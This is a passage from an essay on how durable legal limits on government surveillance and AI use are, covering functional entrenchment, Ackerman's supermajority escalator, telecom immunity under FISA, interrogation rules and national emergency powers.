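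A small *b* is also hard to tell from zero in a short record. If *b* were 0.02, a researcher who followed ten loosened limits for ten years would have about a 13% chance of seeing none restored. The people a limit protects would wait fifty years on average to get it back, so the difference between 0.02 and zero may not matter much to them.

Real recoveries probably come in bunches, so *b* would not be constant. Reporters published at least an outline of many of the biggest post-2001 secrets soon after the attacks, but the public showed little interest. Dana Priest of the Washington Post said none of the early stories "had legs". Congress let Section 702 lapse in 2026, nearly 25 years after the attacks.

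The two states also don't cover Goldsmith's main claim, that powers survive in a narrower and lawful form. If Calder's council passes its murder-case law, a researcher has to record the old ban as either restored or loosened, and a few such decisions could move *b* from near zero to a sizable value. Bauer's doubts about unwritten rules raise the same difficulty. Dartmouth's *Former White House Lawyers Warn About Executive Abuses* (2026) quotes him on the norms of self-restraint that presidents once followed in granting pardons: "I don't think they're going to snap back precisely into place." Norms that came back in a different form would be easier for Goldsmith to accept than for Azmy.

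## The view that durability depends on how a limit is built

Putting Calder's ban in the city charter would have entrenched it through a legal rule. American legislatures can rarely do the same for a statute, because on the usual view they cannot stop their successors from repealing it. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs argue in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015) that politics can protect an ordinary statute just as well. On their account, a law lasts when it changes who has power and what people depend on, and lawmakers can plan for that. If so, there would be no typical outcome for limits on government use of AI, and how long they lasted would depend heavily on choices made at the start.

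### How an ordinary law becomes hard to repeal

Social Security, the American public pension, has no special legal protection, and Congress could abolish it with an ordinary law. Before the programme existed, older Americans were not politically active or especially powerful. The pension gave them something to defend and the means to organise, and politicians became afraid to cut it. President Franklin Roosevelt had planned for this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

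Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment and describe three ways of doing it. A government can pass policies that strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents. It can hand a decision to a body that its opponents will find hard to control, such as a court or a central bank. Or it can change who gets to vote, as the Federalist Party did in 1798 by making immigrants wait fourteen years for citizenship instead of five. That attempt failed because the Federalists lost the election of 1800 and the winners restored the five-year wait.

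An example that Levinson and Sachs borrow from Posner and Vermeule comes closer to Calder's problem. A legislature wants to keep bicycles out of a park for good, so it replaces the concrete paths with gravel. A later legislature may let cyclists back in, but it must first pay for new paths. Face recognition works by comparing a picture with a gallery of known faces. If Calder keeps no searchable gallery and its cameras overwrite their footage after a day, the police chief would have little to work with immediately after the ban was repealed. This safeguard would fail if a supplier brought its own gallery.

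Formal protection also needs political support. James Madison feared that constitutional rights would be "parchment barriers" unless people with power had reasons to uphold them, and Levinson and Sachs extend the point to every kind of legal entrenchment. Political pressure can also keep a law in force past its expiry date. Congress wrote the Bush tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 to lapse in 2010, but their sponsors designed them to create pressure for an extension.

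Agencies and suppliers that come to depend on a surveillance power protect it in much the same way. The pessimists' ratchet therefore looks like a special case of functional entrenchment, in which those who gain from a power are organised and those who lose by it are not.

### Limits that nobody in particular defends

A ban on police face recognition protects every resident a little, but unlike a pension it pays them nothing, and most never find out whether it has protected them. The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied reforms with a similar weakness, including changes to farm subsidies, emissions trading and government purchasing. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes them as reforms on behalf of the general public, without powerful interest groups behind them and often against politicians' own incentives. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argues that lasting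 reforms break up the old "policy subsystem", roughly the officials and interest groups that ran the previous policy together.

Airline deregulation reduced the industry's economic and political cohesion, so the airlines could no longer press as effectively for a return to the old protection. The reform could survive without many grateful passengers to defend it.

This is an argument for banning a technology early. In 2020 Calder's police had no supplier, no trained analysts and no cases solved with the technology, so the ban had few organised opponents. By 2026 the police chief wants the software, and the pharmacies presumably do too. An early ban keeps its advantage only if it stops such a coalition from forming, and a single city cannot stop a supplier from growing by selling to other cities.

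Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) explains that a law is hard to reverse once enacted, and that the public often comes to see it as permanent. Levinson and Sachs cite a study in which a policy change supported by three quarters of Americans had only a 39% chance of becoming law. The difficulty of changing the law protects a limit in a federal statute more than one in a city ordinance.

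Inertia doesn't make a limit broader, however. Older Americans defended Medicare, their public health insurance, as President Lyndon Johnson had been confident they would. But Patashnik and Zelizer note that the programme never led to coverage for other groups, although some of its sponsors had hoped it would. A similar failure to expand may do more damage to a ban on one kind of AI, because newer tools offer a workaround that could make the ban useless.

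Calder could try to create defenders for its ordinance. If the ordinance let residents sue over unlawful searches and recover damages and legal fees, some local lawyers would earn part of their income from these suits and would fight repeal. The cost of the suits might also turn the city's treasurer against the ban. Patashnik's later book *Countermobilization* (2023) is about policy feedback and backlash.

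### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, addressed the narrower problem of how to give a government an emergency power without letting it keep that power. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes letting the government detain suspects for 45 to 60 days after a major terrorist attack, on less evidence than the law normally requires. But the legislature would need a larger majority each time it extended the emergency, a rule Ackerman calls the "supermajoritarian escalator".

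The executive could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. After that the emergency would lapse unless the legislature voted to continue it, for about two months at a time. In a chamber of 100 members, all voting, the rule works like this:

| Vote | Votes needed to continue | Votes that end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| First | 51 | 50 |
| Second, two months later | 60 | 41 |
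| Third, at four months | 70 | 31 |
| Fourth, at six months, and every later vote | 80 | 21 |

Suppose that 92 members support the emergency at first and that five drop away before each new vote. By the fourth vote, six months after the first, support has fallen to 77 and the emergency ends. If renewal took only a simple majority, the emergency would last until the tenth vote, a year and a half after the first, when support would be down to 47. If support instead stayed at 75, the escalator would still end the emergency at six months, but a simple majority would renew it indefinitely.

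Ackerman expects the rule to change how politicians behave. Members who have voted for the emergency twice can oppose it the third time without looking soft on terrorism. A president who knows that 80 votes will be needed has a reason to use the power carefully, but also a reason to hide mistakes, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. The government also could not let an emergency lapse and declare a new one by simple majority the next day, because the threshold would come back down in the same two-month steps.

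The idea of rising thresholds comes from South Africa's constitution. Ackerman does not insist on the exact percentages, and says in The American Prospect that he has "no stake in these particular details".

Minow (2006), in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies*, points out that in the United States the escalator would be an ordinary statute, so a simple majority that lost the vote to extend an emergency could repeal the escalator instead. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects more broadly that Ackerman's account of the problem rules out his solution. If frightened legislators cannot be trusted with emergency powers, it is hard to see why they would respect a rule that constrains them.

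Ackerman anticipated the repeal problem. He imagines an extension failing by 75 votes to 25 and the majority then trying to repeal the statute itself. He thinks some of the 75 would hesitate, because voting to extend an emergency for two months is a smaller step than scrapping the system that controls emergencies. A failed repeal would strengthen the rule. This is plausible, but it means the escalator needs functional entrenchment of its own, which Ackerman only hopes it would have.

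Minow also doubts that fear fades, since Congress renewed the Patriot Act, the main surveillance law passed after the 2001 attacks, more than four years later. But the renewal needed only ordinary majorities, so it is weak evidence that 80% of members would have kept voting for the law every two months.

*The Priority of Morality* (Cole 2004) raises objections that are harder to answer. David Cole, a law professor who had represented detainees, accepts that the escalator might end emergencies on time, but argues that most detentions would come in the first weeks, when a bare majority is enough. Officials may not even need emergency powers. By January 2004 the government had detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals in its antiterrorism efforts, and according to Cole all but three of the domestic detentions relied on ordinary powers, largely immigration law. Cole also objects to letting 21%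 of legislators end an emergency when nobody can know in advance that the threat will be brief.

Cole's point about ordinary powers matters most for AI. Agencies do not declare an emergency before buying location data, so an escalator has no emergency to end. Also, prisoners are released when a detention power lapses, but when a power to collect data lapses, the police keep the data they already have unless another rule requires them to delete it.

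The escalator suits a permission better than a ban. If Calder's nine councillors let the police use face recognition for the pharmacy robberies, they could require five votes at first, then six, seven and eight to renew it. At the fourth vote, any two councillors could end the permission.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

Another proposal builds the limit into the tool. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that developers should design advanced AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people giving the orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the argument to the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employee who breaks the law on an employer's instructions is still answerable for it, which discourages employers from using staff to break the law. An AI agent has no career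 or freedom to lose, so its refusal has to come from its design. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) places the idea in legal alignment, a new field that studies whether and why AI agents should obey the law.

In Calder, such a system would decline the detectives' request to name the man in the doorbell picture, so the ban would hold even without a leak, a lawsuit or an honest review board. The system's refusal would partly replace the check from reluctant employees that Davidson and colleagues fear AI will remove.

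A law-following system would do little against the other ways a limit can weaken. If the council repeals the ban or adds an exception, the system follows the new law. It may also agree to analyse purchased location data, since the law there is unsettled. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some conduct is harmless when people do it but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a system could obey every statute written for human detectives and still read the whole city's records overnight. The paper also notes that many laws depend on a person's intent, a concept that does not apply straightforwardly to software.

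When the law is unclear, someone has to decide what the system should refuse to do. If the agency's own lawyers decide, reinterpreting the law becomes easier than before. Once Calder's city attorney approved ranked lists of faces, every copy of the system would follow that opinion, whereas a sergeant might have objected. If the developer decides, a private company's reading of the law overrides that of public officials, and officials who dislike it can change suppliers.

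A legislature could instead require refusal in every system the government buys, and let only a court or inspector outside the interested officials' control change the settings. Agencies would then gain no advantage by switching suppliers, since all suppliers would have to meet the same rule. But the requirement would itself be a statute, and an agency that found it a nuisance could lobby for an exemption.

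### What the three views predict

Anyone can defend the design view by calling a failed limit badly built, so the view is testable only if its supporters name the features of a well-built limit beforehand. The features used in the table are organised defenders, a decision-maker outside the agency, and a rule that makes continuing a power harder than ending it. "First use" means the point at which officials have used the forbidden tool and found that it works.

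| | Pessimists | Recovery through law or politics | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are secret breaches punished? | Rarely, and legislatures excuse them later | Exposure costs officials their reputations, at least when it shocks the public | Only where victims can find out and sue |
| Do temporary powers end? | Seldom, because legislatures renew them by habit | Some end once fear fades, and others survive with conditions | When renewal takes a growing majority and few people depend on the power |
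| Do overseers stay independent? | No, they drift towards the agency | Unevenly, but leaks, lawsuits and elections make up for weak ones | When the agency's opponents choose them and they can see all the records |
| Do limits on AI survive first use? | Few do | Many become narrower, and voters protect those they care about | Those with organised defenders do |

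## When the law is broken in secret: retroactive immunity

In 1978 Congress gave Americans a right to sue over illegal national security wiretaps. Thirty years later, when customers were using that right against their phone companies, Congress ended the suits by granting the companies retroactive immunity, as the state legislature did for Calder's detectives. The pessimists predict this outcome, but it came only after two and a half years of argument. A similar dispute over interrogation ended with stricter rules than before.

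### What Congress set up in 1978

Before 1978 the FBI could tap a phone by calling AT&T. Morton Halperin, who worked for Henry Kissinger in the Nixon White House, told WNYC Studios that an FBI official would give a number to AT&T's head of security, and AT&T would feed the calls to the local FBI office. Agents listened to Halperin's home phone this way for 21 months.

The Church Committee (1975), a Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses, found that in 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured three telegraph companies that they would face no criminal liability for handing over international telegrams, at least during that administration. He also told them that Congress would consider a law to make the practice plainly legal. Officials drafted one, and the CIA complained in a 1948 memorandum that a rival version would not clearly protect the companies. According to the committee, nobody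 ever introduced the draft in Congress. The companies kept handing over telegrams for nearly thirty years, and the committee found no evidence that they ever asked what the government did with the messages.

After the Watergate scandal, people learned about the wiretaps and sued AT&T. The lawsuits led the company to tell the Ford administration that it could not continue on the word of an FBI official. George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, complained that some companies would not install wiretaps without a judge's approval, according to Truthdig's *Blast From the Spying Past*. Halperin says the administration feared losing the companies' help unless Congress created a legal system for wiretaps.

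The result was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Its final text, in the House of Representatives' *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978), set up a secret court to approve wiretaps of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. Federal officers who wiretapped outside the rules risked five years in prison. The people they overheard could sue anyone who had committed the violation for at least $1,000 or $100 a day, whichever was greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees. A phone company was protected if it held a court order, or a written certification that the law required no order and that all statutory requirements had been met. Halperin (2007), in *Testimony of Morton H. Halperin*, described this as a simple rule that required a company to cooperate if it had one of those papers and refuse if it did not.

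The 1978 Act did not give the companies immunity for their past conduct. But in Halperin's account, AT&T was asking for clear rules, which it got. Congress left the old lawsuits alone, which is a weaker precedent than a vote against immunity would have been.

### Surveillance without warrants

In the weeks after 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept communications into and out of the United States without going to the FISA court. The agency needed the phone companies' help, so the government sent them letters at regular intervals. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007), a report on the bill that became the 2008 Act, every letter stated that the president had authorised the activity. All but one also stated that the attorney general had found it lawful. The remaining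 letter, which covered less than sixty days, cited the judgment of the president's own counsel instead. It almost certainly dates from March 2004, when the Justice Department's leaders, with Jack Goldsmith among their advisers, refused to certify that the programme was lawful. White House officials then visited the attorney general in hospital but failed to change his mind.

The New York Times exposed the programme in December 2005, and Bush confirmed that the NSA was intercepting international communications of people linked to al-Qaeda. Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, described broader surveillance. *Warrantless Wiretapping, Retroactive Immunity, and the Fifth Amendment* (Wagner, 2009) recounts that Klein and other technicians were told to fit a "splitter" to the fibre-optic cables in AT&T's San Francisco building. The splitter copied everything on the cables, including domestic traffic,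 and sent the copy to a room that only a technician with NSA clearance could enter.

Customers filed more than forty suits, and the litigation took its name from *Hepting v. AT&T*, after Tash Hepting, a residential customer. The Senate Intelligence Committee put the total claims at hundreds of billions of dollars. They were so high because FISA sets damages at $100 a day for each customer. The programme ran for at most about 1,950 days, so each customer could claim up to about $195,000, and a million customers could claim up to about $195 billion.

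In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss *Hepting*. The government had invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court on national security grounds, but Walker wrote that the subject of the case was "hardly a secret". He also held that AT&T could not seriously argue that a reasonable company would have thought the alleged dragnet was legal.

The administration put the programme under the FISA court in January 2007. A few months later a second judge of that court issued a ruling that, according to the director of national intelligence, diverted analysts from counterterrorism. In late July Congress heard that the ruling had weakened intelligence collection, and it acted within days. The Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 110-55, the Protect America Act of 2007* (2008) records that a senator introduced the bill on 1 August, both houses had passed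 it by 4 August, and Bush signed it the next day. The act let the government target people abroad without individual court orders. It protected companies that complied from then on, but not for what they had done in earlier years. After a fifteen-day extension, it expired on 16 February 2008. By then Bush had promised to veto any replacement without immunity, as The New York Sun's *Eavesdropping Issue Is Punted Back to the Full Senate* reported.

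### How Section 802 ended the suits

In February 2008 the Senate passed a bill with immunity, 68 to 29. In March the House passed one without it, 213 to 197. The House version would have kept the suits alive and let the companies defend themselves by showing secret documents to the judge. In June the House passed a compromise that included immunity, 293 to 129. On 9 July the Senate voted 66 to 32 against removing the immunity, then passed the bill 69 to 28. Barack Obama voted to remove the immunity and then voted for the bill, although his campaign had promised in 2007 to support a filibuster of any bill that contained it.

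Section 802 of the new Act worked in four steps:

1. The attorney general certified to the judge that at least one of five grounds applied. Three concerned help that a company gave under a FISA court order, a statutory certification or an official directive. Another covered help with the president's programme between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, if a written request had described it as authorised by the president and "determined to be lawful". The last was that the company had not helped at all.
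2. The judge had to accept the certification unless "substantial evidence" was lacking, a standard that defers heavily to the official. The Senate committee's version had been weaker still, and would have let judges reject a certification only for abuse of discretion.
3. If the attorney general swore that disclosure would harm national security, the judge read the evidence in private and could not reveal which ground applied.
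4. The judge dismissed the suit.

In cases about help with the president's programme, the judge had to check that the letter existed, but not whether its legal claim was right. Immunity differs in this way from ratification, in which a legislature approves what the executive did without authority. The Senate committee wrote that its proposal was not an assessment of whether the programme was legal.

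Attorney General Michael Mukasey certified that the companies met at least one of the Act's grounds for immunity, possibly the one for companies that had given the government no help. In 2009 Walker, who had let *Hepting* proceed three years earlier, dismissed the suits. Another section of the Act, still in the U.S. Code under *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, bars states from investigating or punishing the companies. Several state utility commissions had been investigating them, and in July 2007 a federal court had let the investigations continue.

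On appeal, the customers argued that Congress had given the attorney general a power to cancel laws one case at a time. The Ninth Circuit unanimously rejected this argument in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (December 2011), in an opinion by Judge Margaret McKeown. She reasoned that FISA remained law and that the attorney general only triggered a defence Congress had written, as officials do under many other statutes. She also found that the five grounds gave the attorney general enough guidance, particularly in national security, where courts require less of it. The customers knew the possible grounds and had filed hundreds of pages of evidence against them, so in her view the secrecy did not deny them a fair process.

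It was important to the court's reasoning that the customers could still sue the government, which the court called the "primary players in the alleged wiretapping". A law that kept a plausible constitutional claim out of every court would have raised a serious question.

Wagner had argued that the customers' suits were property, because the right to compensation exists from the moment of injury, and that Congress could not take them without paying. In *Ettor v. City of Tacoma* (1913), the Supreme Court had held that a later repeal could not end a landowner's claim for damage from street works. But in 1947 Congress ended thousands of workers' claims for back pay without compensation, and a federal appeals court upheld that law. The Ninth Circuit assumed, without deciding, that the customers had a property right, but held that they had received enough process. A companion ruling rejected the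 claim that immunity was an unconstitutional taking (Rozenshtein, 2011, *Ninth Circuit Upholds Telecom Immunity for Warrantless Wiretapping*).

In October 2012 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear the case. Insurance Journal reported that the Obama administration had defended the immunity as a way to protect state secrets and encourage companies to cooperate.

### Whether the companies deserved it

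In the autumn of 2001, phone companies' lawyers had letters saying that the president had authorised the surveillance and that the attorney general had found it lawful. The country was expecting another attack. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded from the letters that the companies had acted in good faith, and that conclusion seems reasonable for the first months.

It is harder to believe that the companies acted in good faith later on. The immunity period ran until January 2007, thirteen months after the Times had published the story and the legality of the programme had become a national argument. FISA also set out which documents the companies should ask for, and the committee accepted that the existing statutory forms were "greatly preferred". At least one company seems to have insisted on a court order. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest, a Denver phone company, had refused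 to give the NSA its customers' call records without one.

Supporters of immunity had a better argument about secrecy. The government claimed the state secrets privilege over whether any company had helped, so a company with a valid court order could not show it to the judge, and one that had refused to take part could not prove it. This was unjust, but the House bill of March 2008 would have dealt with it by letting judges see the evidence in private. Wagner proposed adding a cap on damages and a compensation fund that customers could choose instead of suing, which would have addressed the fear that lawsuits would bankrupt phone companies.

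The committee worried mainly that companies would hesitate over lawful requests in future. It also worried that, given immunity, they might stop insisting on proper documents before helping, a safeguard that matters because companies see a request before any customer or judge does. It therefore limited the immunity to one programme and one period, calling it a "one-time response to an unparalleled national experience". Section 802 has no expiry date, but the ground for immunity that applies to the president's programme covers nothing after January 2007.

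### The suits that remained

Opponents said that immunity removed the only effective sanction. Events after 2008 mostly support them, because the suits against the government failed too.

Carolyn Jewel, one of the *Hepting* plaintiffs, sued the NSA in September 2008. The suit alleged a dragnet covering the calls and emails of tens of millions of Americans, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. The Ninth Circuit let Jewel's case go forward on the same day it upheld the companies' immunity. The case was back before that court in 2015 with the main questions still open. The record of a later appeal, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2019), a digital rights group that represented Jewel, includes a declaration from Edward Snowden and a draft report by the NSA's inspector general. Even so, the trial judge had ruled for the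 government in spring 2019, finding that Jewel could not prove her case without state secrets. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

Other plaintiffs lost on similar grounds. In 2006 a judge in Detroit declared the programme illegal in a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had intercepted their own communications. The Intercept (2015) reported that a suit over the NSA's collection of phone records failed for the same reason in 2015, two years after Snowden revealed that programme.

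An Islamic charity came closest to winning, after the government accidentally sent the charity's lawyers a classified document. In 2010 Judge Walker found the government liable, and he later awarded two of the lawyers about $20,000 each. The Ninth Circuit overturned the award in August 2012. The government can be sued only if Congress consents, and the court held that FISA's damages section did not give that consent. Eight months earlier, the same court had upheld the companies' immunity partly because customers could still sue the government.

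FISA carries criminal penalties, but the Justice Department charged nobody for the surveillance. It did investigate who had told the Times about the programme.

Congress could have transferred the companies' liability to the government, as it did in 1976 when manufacturers would not make a swine flu vaccine for fear of lawsuits. That statute protected the manufacturers and let injured people sue the United States instead. The Act of 2008 left customers with only the government to sue, but did not give up the government's immunity or its power to withhold the evidence.

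### Legalising illegality

Legislatures were excusing officials who broke the law long before they regulated wiretaps. The English lawyer A. V. Dicey, whose *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885) shaped British ideas about the rule of law, called an indemnity act "the legalisation of illegality". Parliament passed one nearly every year from 1727 to 1828 to excuse Protestant dissenters who had taken public office without the religious test the law required. Dicey thought indemnity could be compatible with the rule of law because officials who exceeded their powers in an emergency had to ask Parliament for relief, and they were careful because they could not be sure of getting it, especially if the public suspected them of gross abuse.

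The United States copied the device in the Civil War. In March 1863 Congress authorised President Lincoln to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's imprisonment. Lincoln had already been suspending it without Congress's approval. The same Act made a presidential order a defence against any suit or prosecution over arrests and searches during the rebellion. In return, officials had to give federal judges lists of the civilians they held in states where the courts were working, and judges were to release those whom a grand jury had not charged.

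The 2008 Act followed this pattern, since it also gave the FISA court a larger role in approving surveillance of people abroad. But Dicey's safeguard works only if the legislature knows what it is forgiving. Almost all members of Congress first learned of the programme from a newspaper. The Senate committee, which knew more than most, received the text of the president's authorisations and the legal opinions behind them on 9 October 2007, seventeen days before it published its case for immunity.

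### Interrogation, where the rules tightened again

Congress also forgave officials for their treatment of prisoners. A 1994 law made it a crime for Americans to torture people abroad. In August 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. The CIA waterboarded three prisoners, making them feel they were drowning, and used prolonged sleep deprivation and other harsh methods on more. Goldsmith withdrew the advice in 2004, but later opinions approved the methods again.

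Congress then tightened the rules and excused past conduct in the same laws. In 2005 Senator John McCain, who had been tortured as a prisoner of war in North Vietnam, proposed banning cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody and limiting military interrogators to the methods in the army's published field manual. The Senate approved the proposal by 90 votes to 9. In negotiations, the White House won a defence for interrogators who had used officially approved methods, provided they did not know the methods were unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either.

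In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the basic protections of the Geneva Conventions covered al-Qaeda prisoners, which exposed interrogators to war crimes charges. The Military Commissions Act, passed that autumn, narrowed the definition of those crimes and backdated the change to 1997. It also extended the legal defence created in 2005 to acts since 11 September 2001 and barred foreign prisoners from suing over their treatment.

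The CIA was still free to use methods outside the manual. In 2008 Bush vetoed a bill that would have limited the agency to the manual, and Obama imposed that limit by executive order in January 2009. Congress put it into a statute in 2015, after the Senate voted 78 to 21 in favor. The statute binds every agency that holds prisoners in armed conflict but exempts law enforcement officers such as the FBI's. It requires the government to publish changes to the manual thirty days before they take effect, which makes secret reinterpretation much harder.

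Within months, Donald Trump was promising voters he would bring back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse". As president in 2017, he said that torture worked but that he would defer to his defence secretary, James Mattis, who disagreed. Officials drafted an order to review interrogation policy, but Trump never signed it in that form. The statute was still in force when his term ended.

Several things helped the rules recover. Photographs from Abu Ghraib had shown the public what abuse looked like. Military lawyers objected early, partly because American soldiers might be taken prisoner. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the CIA's harsh methods had not produced unique intelligence that saved lives. The CIA disputed this, but few officials wanted to resume the methods. The statute therefore outlasted a president who wanted to use the method it forbids, but no agency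 has yet wanted to use that method while the statute was in force.

Forgiving past conduct may even have made reform easier. In 2012 the Justice Department closed its last investigation into the CIA's interrogations without charges, so by 2015 a stricter rule put nobody at risk of prison. Immunity alone therefore does not show that a legal limit has permanently failed. But agencies never doubted that intercepting communications was useful, and the same is likely to be true of AI analysis of personal data.

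### What an AI supplier would infer

An AI supplier that learned from the phone companies' experience would collect signed letters. If it helped the government, it could reasonably hope for immunity if the secret came out. If it refused, it would gain little. Section 802 gave Qwest nothing for refusing, and a refusal can also bring penalties, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

Suppose a supplier expects $2 billion in damages if a secret programme becomes public, and puts the chance of that at 30%. If it expects no immunity, its expected loss is $600 million, probably more than its profit on the contract. If it thinks Congress would grant immunity nine times in ten, the expected loss falls to $60 million. The figures are invented, but they show how a "one-time" immunity can weaken a legal limit for decades if it leads suppliers to believe that Congress might grant immunity again.

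An AI supplier might also doubt that Congress would protect it as it protected the phone companies. The Senate committee wanted to protect those companies because intelligence agencies could not work without them, so an AI company that an agency can replace has a weaker case for immunity. But it may also need immunity less. FISA's damages of $100 a day made illegal wiretapping expensive, while no federal statute clearly gives damages to people whose location data an agency has bought and searched with AI.

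Two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, ran a company that helped design and carry out the CIA's interrogation methods. The CIA paid the company $81 million before ending the contract in 2009, and had agreed in 2007 to cover its legal costs. In 2015 two former prisoners and the family of a third, who had died in custody, sued the psychologists. The judge refused to dismiss the case, and the parties settled in 2017. A supplier can therefore lose its contract after a scandal and be sued years later, though the government may cover its legal costs.

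Suppliers behave better when the law gives them a way to object. After the Protect America Act took effect, Yahoo refused to obey a government directive and challenged it before the FISA court. Yahoo lost, and complied after the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day, but a judge had at least examined the directive. FISA lets a company bring such a challenge when the government demands its help with surveillance, but not when an agency asks an AI supplier to search data the agency has already bought.

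## Whether emergency and temporary powers end

The 2008 law that ended the suits against the phone companies also created Section 702. The immunity had no expiry date, but Congress set Section 702 to lapse at the end of 2012. Legislators often put a time limit on a power that worries them, because doubtful members find it easier to vote for something temporary and can hope that a calmer legislature will reconsider it.

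Congress renewed Section 702 three times and then let it lapse in June 2026. The lapse counts against the pessimistic view that legislatures renew temporary powers out of habit, but the agencies are still collecting under Section 702 and may soon get the full power back. Older American and French powers offer a longer record of what an expiry date does.

### Emergencies that presidents renew

Many American statutes give the president extra powers during a national emergency, such as freezing foreign assets or redirecting money for military construction. Until the 1970s, no law required an emergency to end. In 1973 a Senate committee found four still in force, according to Little, a writer for History.com. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933.

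The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended those four emergencies and set rules for new ones. POGO, a watchdog group, describes three safeguards in the act. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could end one at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign. Congress would also regularly consider whether each emergency should continue.

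The concurrent resolution was a legislative veto, which let Congress give the executive a power and cancel particular uses of it without passing a new law. The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, stay in the country, and the House of Representatives alone had overruled them by resolution. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress therefore amended the 1976 Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, as GlyphSignal's *National Emergencies Act* explains. The president can veto a joint resolution, so in practice Congress needs two thirds of each house to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

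This change decided the outcome in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall with money that Congress had refused him. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate voted 59 to 41, which would have been enough under the 1976 rule. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. In 2023 a resolution did end the Covid emergency, but President Biden signed it and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

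Annual expiry has done even less, since the president who holds the power also decides whether to renew it. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 33 emergencies declared between November 1979 and 14 September 2001. Presidents revoked 22 of them, sometimes by folding an old emergency into a new one. Nine were still in force in June 2026, including the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Only one on the list ended because the president did not renew it, in 2013, and by then a newer emergency protected the same Russian assets. Another, also over Iran, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

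The number of U.S. national emergencies in effect keeps rising. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reported 30 in February 2019, and *The Preamble's Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a later total of 48 in its title. Presidents declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review (2025), and Trump has declared them much faster since then.

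These numbers exaggerate the ratchet somewhat. FAS (2019) reported that all but three of the 34 emergencies in force in October 2019 rested on the statute for economic sanctions. Sanctions on a hostile government may reasonably last as long as the hostility does, and they restrict most Americans very little. But the Act provides no way to tell emergencies that people still want from those that merely continue, because Congress never has to vote for either. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would limit an emergency to 20 session days at first. If Congress then had to approve any extension, the president would have to find the votes, as under Ackerman's escalator.

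### Emergency rules across countries

About nine in ten constitutions worldwide contain emergency rules. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt built an index of how much these rules favour the executive. It scores six features, including who may declare an emergency, who must approve it, and whether the government may then suspend rights.

In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt used natural disasters to test whether emergency powers help governments save lives. In disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Basic rights also suffered more afterwards where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

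I put more weight on the finding about rights than on the one about deaths. Countries that give their executives sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or weaker building codes, and statistical controls only partly remove the effect of such differences. An earlier paper on terrorism by the same two economists is consistent with the finding about rights. It found that governments generally become more repressive once they declare an emergency, and are less likely to declare one in an election year. Neither result measures how long emergencies last, but both suggest that the rules for starting one matter. That would be surprising if law were as weak as Posner and Vermeule believe.

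### The Patriot Act powers that did lapse

The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, along with a provision added in 2004. These three covered business records (Section 215), single court orders that could follow a suspect who kept changing phones, and surveillance of a foreign suspect with no known link to a foreign government or group.

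In June 2015 all three Patriot Act provisions lapsed for about two days. A federal appeals court had just ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records that Snowden had exposed. Senate leaders wanted to renew the provisions unchanged but couldn't find the votes. Congress instead passed the USA Freedom Act, which renewed them until 2019 and ended the bulk collection. The expiry date helped force this reform, because members who wanted to keep the other powers had to accept the end of bulk collection.

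Congress missed the next deadline, and the three provisions lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal, but the two houses had not agreed on one. In May the Senate passed its own version by 80 votes to 16. An amendment to require a warrant for Americans' web browsing and search records failed by one vote. Trump then threatened a veto, House leaders withdrew the bill, and Congress did not restore the powers.

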